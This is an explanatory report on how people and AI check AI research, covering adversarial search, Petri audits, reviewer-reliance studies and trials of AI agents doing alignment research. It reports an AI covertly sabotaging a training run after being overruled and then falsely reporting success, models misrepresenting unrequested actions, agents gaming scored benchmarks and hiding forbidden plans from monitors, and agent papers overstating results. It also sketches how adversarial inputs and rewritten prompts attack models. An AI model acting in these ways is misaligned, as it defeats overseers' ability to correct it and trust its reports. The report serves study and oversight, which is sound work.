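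The wording of a request can affect whether an agent finds a bug. Category Labs had a function meant to ensure that accounts kept enough money to pay later transaction fees, and a bug in it had crashed a computer on the company's test network. In repeated trials in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find the bug from the code and a design document. The company then gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a sketch of a proof, and Claude wrote a bogus one. When the company asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, Claude found the bug. Category Labs says that agents often spend days trying to prove a false property, then refute it immediately when asked to. These trials come from one company, which warns that its samples are small.

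Some projects give the search for counterexamples to a separate agent. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), a "refuter" starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, empty or about the wrong thing. It tries extreme cases, checks for missing conditions and, where possible, writes any counterexample as Lean code. Another agent reruns the code before anyone changes the statement.

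*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a more ambitious search for errors. Its proof assumed results from earlier papers, and if the Lean version of any of them had been false, the main theorem could have been vacuous, proving nothing. A GPT-6 Astra agent spent several hours looking for counterexamples to these results. It also tried to prove a stronger theorem than the researchers thought possible, since success would have suggested a problem with the assumptions.

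If a refuter catches nine out of ten false statements, its failure to refute a statement is some evidence that the statement is true. The paper on Hamilton's theorem therefore goes slightly too far when it says that failing to find a counterexample "is not evidence of truth". The strength of the evidence depends on the refuter's record on statements of the same kind.

### Adversarial search on neural networks

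A search for inputs that fool a neural network can use the network's own calculations. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to misread a stop sign, without changing any pixel by more than 1 per cent. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it:

*x* ← *x* + *α* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the image, *α* is the step size, and ∇*L* gives the effect of each pixel on the error *L*. If a pixel has changed by more than 1 per cent, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The attacker repeats these steps until the label changes or time runs out.

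If the attack changes the label, it has found a counterexample to the claim that the classifier is reliable within that range. If the label stays the same, the attack may have got stuck, and a different starting point or a better method might still find a counterexample. Only a verifier, which covers every image in the range, can rule out that one exists.

Text is harder to search this way because words can't be changed gradually. Attackers can instead swap individual tokens, or have another language model rewrite a prompt each time the target model refuses it. Automated audits extend this rewriting method to long conversations.

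### Audits run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a widely used auditing program that uses three models. A researcher writes a scenario, called a seed instruction, in ordinary English. The auditor model then plays the user and invents whatever else the scenario needs, such as company emails or the output of software tools. If the model under test, called the target, refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception of the user. Petri came with 36 such scales.

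Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports 1,086 scores for each target model, from 181 scenarios, two auditors and three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them. More recently, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, but found that Mythos 5.1 was a slight step back on overall misaligned behaviour.

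*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) used Petri to look for specific failures. In one scenario, an AI agent has objected to how its fictional team is about to train a model, and the project leader has overruled it. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file needed for the training with zeros, so the procedure did nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the leader asked direct questions.

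| Model | Runs | Covert sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 1 |
| Ten other models | 200 | 0 |

By the rule of three, the 200 runs without misbehaviour limit the average rate across the ten models to about 1.5 per cent in this scenario. But each model had only 20 runs, so any one of them could have a rate of up to about 14 per cent. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario largely by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they caution that a low rate for another model may mean only that they hadn't found the version most likely to make it misbehave.

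The auditor's instructions can change the results too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents would cheat on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a similar benchmark, the average cheating score rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase came from the benchmark's abstract, which was included with the transcripts. When they gave the auditor a real codebase to draw on, one pairing's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets were the same in every test, so a low score may reflect a poor search rather than a well-behaved model.

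Making audits more realistic can raise or lower a model's scores for concerning behaviour. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026), auditors revised each message to make it more like ordinary use, and scores rose for three models but fell for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's earlier failures had come largely from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, when it had evidence of wrongdoing and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits no longer created those situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along more often with harmful requests that were part of routine work. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes another way to bring audits closer to real use, by running the target inside actual coding software with its usual instructions and tools.

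Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use, which weakens the evidence from any audit that finds nothing.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

People can disagree about whether a transcript shows misconduct, whereas anyone can confirm that Alpöge's function sends two points to the same place. In some of Anthropic's scenarios, a model read documents showing that its company was dumping clean water into the ocean. The documents said that this was harmless but should be kept quiet, and some models tried to report the company anyway. Anthropic regards such reports as inappropriate for current models, partly because these models often misunderstand their situation, but others might prefer a model that errs on the side of reporting.

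In Petri, the judge model makes this decision first. Judges often differ, and Anthropic found that GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, whose agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's biases, but not of mistakes that all the judges make. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about evaluators from the same model family, which may agree because they share assumptions. One remedy is to compare the judge's ratings with people's, as *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) did in a study of 24 models and 904 scenarios.

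People can use Petri as a tool if they read the transcripts it flags, because they can see what the model did and decide for themselves whether it was wrong. To check a low average score, they would have to read a sample of the transcripts that the judge passed and consider whether the scenarios would have exposed the failures they care about. Anthropic itself says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the scenarios were likely to provoke each behaviour.

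### Counterexamples to alignment proposals

Researchers can also look for counterexamples to a training method before anyone has built the system it is meant for. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes one such procedure. A "builder" proposes a method for training an AI system, and a "breaker", who can be the same researcher, describes a plausible way in which the method could produce a system that misleads people. The builder then revises the method, and the breaker looks for another counterexample.

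The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault on camera, but the AI may know things the camera doesn't show. The builder suggests training the AI to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding answers that people judge correct. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, instead of reporting what it knows. Both strategies earn the same reward as long as people judge correctly. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, an AI that predicts human beliefs will say the diamond is safe.

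The builder might then penalise complicated strategies, hoping that the honest one is simpler. The breaker can reply that the AI's knowledge may be so unlike human concepts that translating it honestly is more complicated than predicting what a person would think. The penalty would then favour the dishonest strategy.

These counterexamples are easier to produce than Alpöge's, since the breaker only has to describe a case that could plausibly happen. Researchers can therefore reject a weak method without the cost or danger of training a powerful model. But no calculation can settle whether a case is plausible. An AI system could act as the breaker and suggest hundreds of cases. A researcher could follow and judge each one separately, which is much easier than judging a complete argument that the method is safe. If the system suggested none, the researcher would still have to ask whether a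 better breaker would have found one.

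## Experiments on whether AI assistance makes people better checkers

Experimenters test whether AI assistance helps people find mistakes in AI research by planting errors in a paper or choosing questions whose answers they already know. They then compare how many mistakes people catch with and without assistance.

### What reviewers find without help

Peer reviewers miss most errors planted in papers. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers, and more than 400 reviewers for the *BMJ* examined each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors on average, or about 30 per cent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that reviewers found between a quarter and a third of planted errors across several controlled trials.

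Reviewers seem to do no better on unaltered papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of medical trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training, mentoring and feedback on review quality, though the results varied enough between trials that a modest benefit is still possible.

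Journals partly make up for this by using several reviewers. If three reviewers each found 29 per cent of the errors independently, together they would find about 64 per cent (1 − 0.71³). They would find fewer if they all noticed the same obvious errors.

Reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good enough to publish. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

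κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommended half of all papers, they would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and about 58 per cent of the time with a kappa of 0.17.

Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is. If two reviewers each recommend 90 per cent of papers, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, so even 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.17. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for other measures. Using one of them, it found that a German journal's reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. Reviewers of grant applications also disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) tested possible explanations,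 including reviewers' experience and expertise, on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects.

### When it helps to rely on an assistant

An AI assistant can correct a person's mistake when the person would have been wrong alone and the assistant right, and in the reverse case it can talk the person out of a correct answer.

| | Person alone would be right | Person alone would be wrong |
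| --- | --- | --- |
| **Assistant is right** | Nothing needs to change | Accepting the answer is useful reliance, and rejecting it is underreliance |
| **Assistant is wrong** | Accepting the answer is overreliance | Accepting the answer replaces one mistake with another, or confirms it |

Suppose a person and an assistant each judge 100 claims. Both are right about 60, only the assistant is right about 20, only the person is right about 10, and both are wrong about 10. Alone, the person would score 70 and the assistant 80. If the person accepts the assistant's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who is right, the score is 75. This is better than the person's score alone, but worse than if the assistant had judged every claim. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would score 90.

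Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses differences in standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means that the average person with AI would outperform about 74 per cent of people without it.

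When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two produced better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

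This is discouraging for alignment research, because people will increasingly have to check systems that outperform them at most of the work. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. But in more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The results also varied widely, and the experiments predate current models.

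OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that looked for bugs in code, fits the pattern. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also mention that a critic that reports more faults catches more real ones but makes more up. A person then has to sort the real faults from the invented ones, which is hard unless running the code settles the matter.

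Training can make this sorting harder. Like Bowkis and colleagues, Jain and colleagues worry that training on human approval can reward answers that only look good. More of an assistant's mistakes would then be convincing, which would increase overreliance even if it made no more mistakes.

### Showing evidence and showing a verdict

In a study at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested whether the way an assistant presents its work affects overreliance. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. It repeats this process 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict.

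The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI assistance, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3 per cent compared with 60.5 per cent. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

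They then tested nine forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. A different group of about 70 people used each form, and another group worked without help. The table compares some of the assisted groups with the unassisted one.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
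| Search results and selected quotations | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No significant change (61.5% and 64.0%) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Significantly worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Only quotations without reasoning or a verdict significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. People could sometimes use them to reach the right answer even when the AI had reached the wrong one. The opposing arguments, which resembled a single round of debate, caused no overreliance, but people may have ignored them, since they contained twice as much text as any other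 form of assistance.

The evidence that verdicts can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. When people saw a wrong verdict along with the reasoning for it, their accuracy dropped by far more than chance would plausibly explain (*p* < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023. If none of the nine forms of assistance made any difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of at least one *p*-value that low.

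In a follow-up, 264 people used the quotations. When their majority votes replaced the unassisted ones on the 280 difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

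By the last round, practice had raised unassisted people's accuracy from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full explanation with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. An assistant that helps beginners can therefore make people less accurate once they have become good at the task.

Showing evidence first is still a sensible default for a tool meant to extend understanding. It gives people something to check, and verdicts add a risk of overreliance. But the AI also selects the evidence. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page and warned people that it might be untrustworthy or irrelevant. Neither measure would reveal a better source that the AI had left out.

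### An experiment with a corrupted paper

The evidence for a claim in a research paper may be scattered through thousands of lines of code, so a reviewer needs help finding it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for this in *DiscoveryAgent*. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that carries out research and saves a record of each step. A separate audit agent answers a scientist's questions about the work by searching these records, which it cannot change.

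Queen and colleagues generated a paper about the system's research on protein mutations and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or records. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find mistakes. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the audit agent and the full research records.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
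| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The reviewers with the audit agent found 14 times as many inserted errors as the four reviewers without it, but that ratio is very uncertain because those four found only one inserted error between them. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

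Only one group had the full records, so the study can't separate the benefit of the agent from that of the records. In a related test, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from another DiscoveryAgent project and asked an audit agent to find them without human help. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of claims it flagged that were in fact altered. The agent clearly needed the records, scoring 0.965 out of 1 with them and 0.268 with only the report. People might also have found more errors with the records but no agent, though an hour is not long to search them.

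It is unclear whether the human reviewers contributed to the high score, because the experiment compared people who had the agent with people who didn't, and did not test the agent alone on the same paper. It therefore made only the easier of Vaccaro and colleagues' two comparisons. In one session, a reviewer did correct the agent, which had reported a statistical inconsistency but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

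In another session, a reviewer asked the agent to audit the paper's methods, and it found that the numerical precision stated in the paper did not match the code. It cited the code and the research records, so the reviewer could check the evidence. Used this way, the agent extends understanding. A reviewer who copied its list of errors without checking the evidence would have found just as many, and the study's score would not distinguish the two uses.

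### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of its 22,977 submissions an AI review alongside the human ones, for less than a dollar per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In a survey, 46.6 per cent of the reviewers and organisers who responded said that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4 per cent said that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they don't show how many more errors people found because of the AI reviews.

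Adding more AI reviewers might catch errors that a single reviewer misses. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of statements, the right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

The majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Kohli measured the overlap with a formula for the effective number of independent votes:

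*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between two models' errors. *r* is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. Kohli found an average of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

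Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas it would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies helped little, and the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

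Kohli estimates that ten people's votes would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on tasks of this kind. The comparison favours people, though, because the reference answers came from the same pool of people, so a mistake made by most of them counted as correct.

Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models averaged 92 per cent accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, they averaged 71 per cent accuracy and the correlation was 0.60.

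Adding weaker models that make different errors gave mixed results. On the first set of cases, a panel of eleven models, including the three newest and five small open models, was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. But its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three newest models alone. On the safety cases the larger panel did better, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent. Accepting less accurate models to get more independent errors is more useful when the best models are often wrong than when they are nearly always right.

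A laboratory that asks three models to review a safety assessment could therefore mistake one shared blind spot for three separate confirmations. The same problem affects Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers, which all depend on one assumption. Human reviewers who are less accurate than the models can still help if they make different mistakes. In the DeepMind study, people improved the overall result because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI.

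### Questions without known answers

Experimenters can measure overreliance only if they know when the assistant is wrong. Jain and colleagues judged single sentences partly because the right answers were easier to establish for them than for whole responses. They expect such studies to get harder as AI improves, because experts will be less able to supply answers that are more reliable than the AI's. For some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get such answers.

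The DiscoveryAgent experiment also used only planted errors that a reviewer could find by comparing the paper with the code or records, but research can match its records and still be wrong. In a separate genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same gene. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated every gene starting with "CD" as related. An accurate description of this method would match the records, so a reviewer would need to know some biology to object. AI reviewers may also be worse at catching this kind of error. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which agents reliably caught technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context.

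The most important judgments in alignment are closer to the genetics example than to fact-checking. A quotation can't settle whether a model that passed a thousand tests will behave well in an untested situation, the way it can settle a historical date. People can have all the evidence and still not know what it implies, so an assistant that shows evidence without a verdict might help much less than it does in fact-checking. People might also be more vulnerable to errors in the assistant's reasoning, since they would have no quick way to test it.

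The sessions were also short. People in the DeepMind study worked for one to three hours at a time, and the DiscoveryAgent reviewers had one hour. A single session can't show whether a researcher who works with an assistant for months is more likely to learn where it tends to fail or to stop checking after it has been right a hundred times in a row.

Carlsmith's proposed string theory test would be closer to the real problem, because the physicists would have to work through difficult ideas outside their expertise. But specialists could grade the results only because string theorists have already done the research, and nobody has yet done the equivalent research on aligning systems more capable than people.

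## Trials in which AI agents did the research

AI agents have carried out alignment projects from the first idea to the final result. They have done best on problems where a program could score each attempt.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a trial on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for supervising AI systems more capable than people. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a stronger model learns from the weak model's attempts at good answers, some of which are wrong. Researchers look for training methods that help the strong model outperform the weak one.

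They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the teacher's score, *s* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the score it could reach by learning from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 per cent by learning from the teacher, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75.

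Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. In the example above, these results would correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4 per cent. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent each method to a server that returned its PGR. Together they worked for 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours.

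The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and read off the answer. Neither trick helps people supervise a far more capable system, since they may have no tests to run. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries, but their scores alone would not have exposed the cheating.

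The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. Their best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on code, with 0.47. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic suggests that this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested only one idea at that scale, but also says that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

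In this trial the server scored the results, and people could inspect the agents' code and findings. Anthropic says it can still interpret what the agents did and why, but worries that later agents could produce an "alien science" that people can't verify. Its researchers evidently did not understand the best method well enough to predict whether it would work on Sonnet 4.

### Ten alignment failures

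Anthropic's second trial, from August, is the study mentioned earlier, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which covered ten known alignment failures. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents wrote training methods, tried them on small open models for about half an hour at a time, and built on the ones that scored best.

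Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that scored 80, 80 and 10 per cent on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. If it made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score would be zero.

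On deception, here meaning that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs. Proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 per cent, but this compares the agents' best work with the researchers' typical work. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. That proposal would have closed about 65 per cent of the gap if the difference is in percentage points, or about 71 per cent if it is relative.

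The human researchers were also disadvantaged because they had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test it and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that agents can find promising methods at a scale people can't match, and that people could then refine those methods.

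For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always improved results in Petri's simulated conversations. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential for the gains to carry over. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the team's best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 per cent on the other.

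A higher score also did not always mean a safer model. On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, so moving from the middle of the rankings to the top brought no measurable reduction in deception.

Anthropic's summary of the trial says that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The trial's statistical check did not flag any of these drops, but it could miss losses of up to 11 to 13 points. Although any one of the drops could easily be due to chance, a drop in all ten cases probably isn't.

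### What people could see

Programs and AI models did most of the judging in the August trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the Petri conversations, while Claude Opus 4.8 monitored agents that were also based on Opus 4.8. People chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it.

The agents had to make their work readable. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it, and could not revise the paper after seeing the result. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

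Another monitor checked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, the agent had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour there, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

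People can understand at least some of the agents' methods. The best human proposal on deception and the best agent method shared the central idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether the prompt contained a true or a false statement, so a model that learned to contradict every statement would fail on half of the examples.

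For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, Chen and colleagues investigated why the agents' method worked by repeating the search with some techniques forbidden. When agents could only have the model imitate good answers, their best method closed 4.5 per cent of the gap. When they could also train it to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself, this rose to 18.7 per cent, and with no restrictions it was 26.4 per cent. People therefore learned which technique mattered most, but from only one run of each kind, and from a further experiment rather than from the agents' papers.

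The papers may also become harder to follow. In every run, the agents' methods grew more complex over time, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complex ones scored little or no better.

### Why the problems had scores

Anthropic chose problems with objective measures of success for both trials. Chen and colleagues give three reasons: public benchmarks already exist for many alignment failures, researchers spend a lot of time on the slow cycle of proposing and testing fixes, and such problems are comparatively safe to automate. For the last reason, they cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that agents are most dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets their errors through. With a benchmark, a person doesn't have to judge whether each fix works.

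People still have to decide what the benchmark should reward. In a larger experiment, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. One method scored 48, but it taught the model to refuse harmless requests. The best method that passed a check for this scored 21.6. Without the check, the agents would have delivered the less useful model as their best result. Chen and colleagues had expected this problem, but a laboratory might not anticipate others.

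In another experiment, closer to the hand-over that laboratories have in mind, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. However, the agent had spent those hours trying to improve the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on a withheld test would be.

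### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that no program could grade. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model usage and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

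Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and reviewed the literature, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. They made mistakes in interpreting their results and deciding what to do next.

One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data, such as patient records from a different kind of hospital. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that all attempts must fail.

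The other agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. They ran an AI reviewer on their drafts, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. These reviews might suggest that AI is already better at judging research than at doing it, although both papers were bad and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the AI reviewer might reject everything.

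Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

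These reviewers understood the work better than the judges in Anthropic's trials did, and could explain exactly why it fell short because they had spent months on the same question. The rest of the team could also read the agents' code and logs. A lab that delegates a new problem won't have a reviewer who has already solved it.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The agents had not seen the human method, but Epoch could compare their results with it.

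The agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) explain that the agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of this. If chance varies a method's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points too high. Epoch's researcher could correct for this by reading the transcripts, but someone with only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the correction, so there was hardly any success to explain.

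### Real numbers in the wrong place

The numbers in an agent's paper are often real but describe something other than what the paper claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in the physical and computational sciences. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed an AI judge's integrity checks.

Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 that lacked proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind.

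| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the proposed method (0.9992) | A run of the method it was supposed to beat |
| Average error over three runs | The error from a single run |
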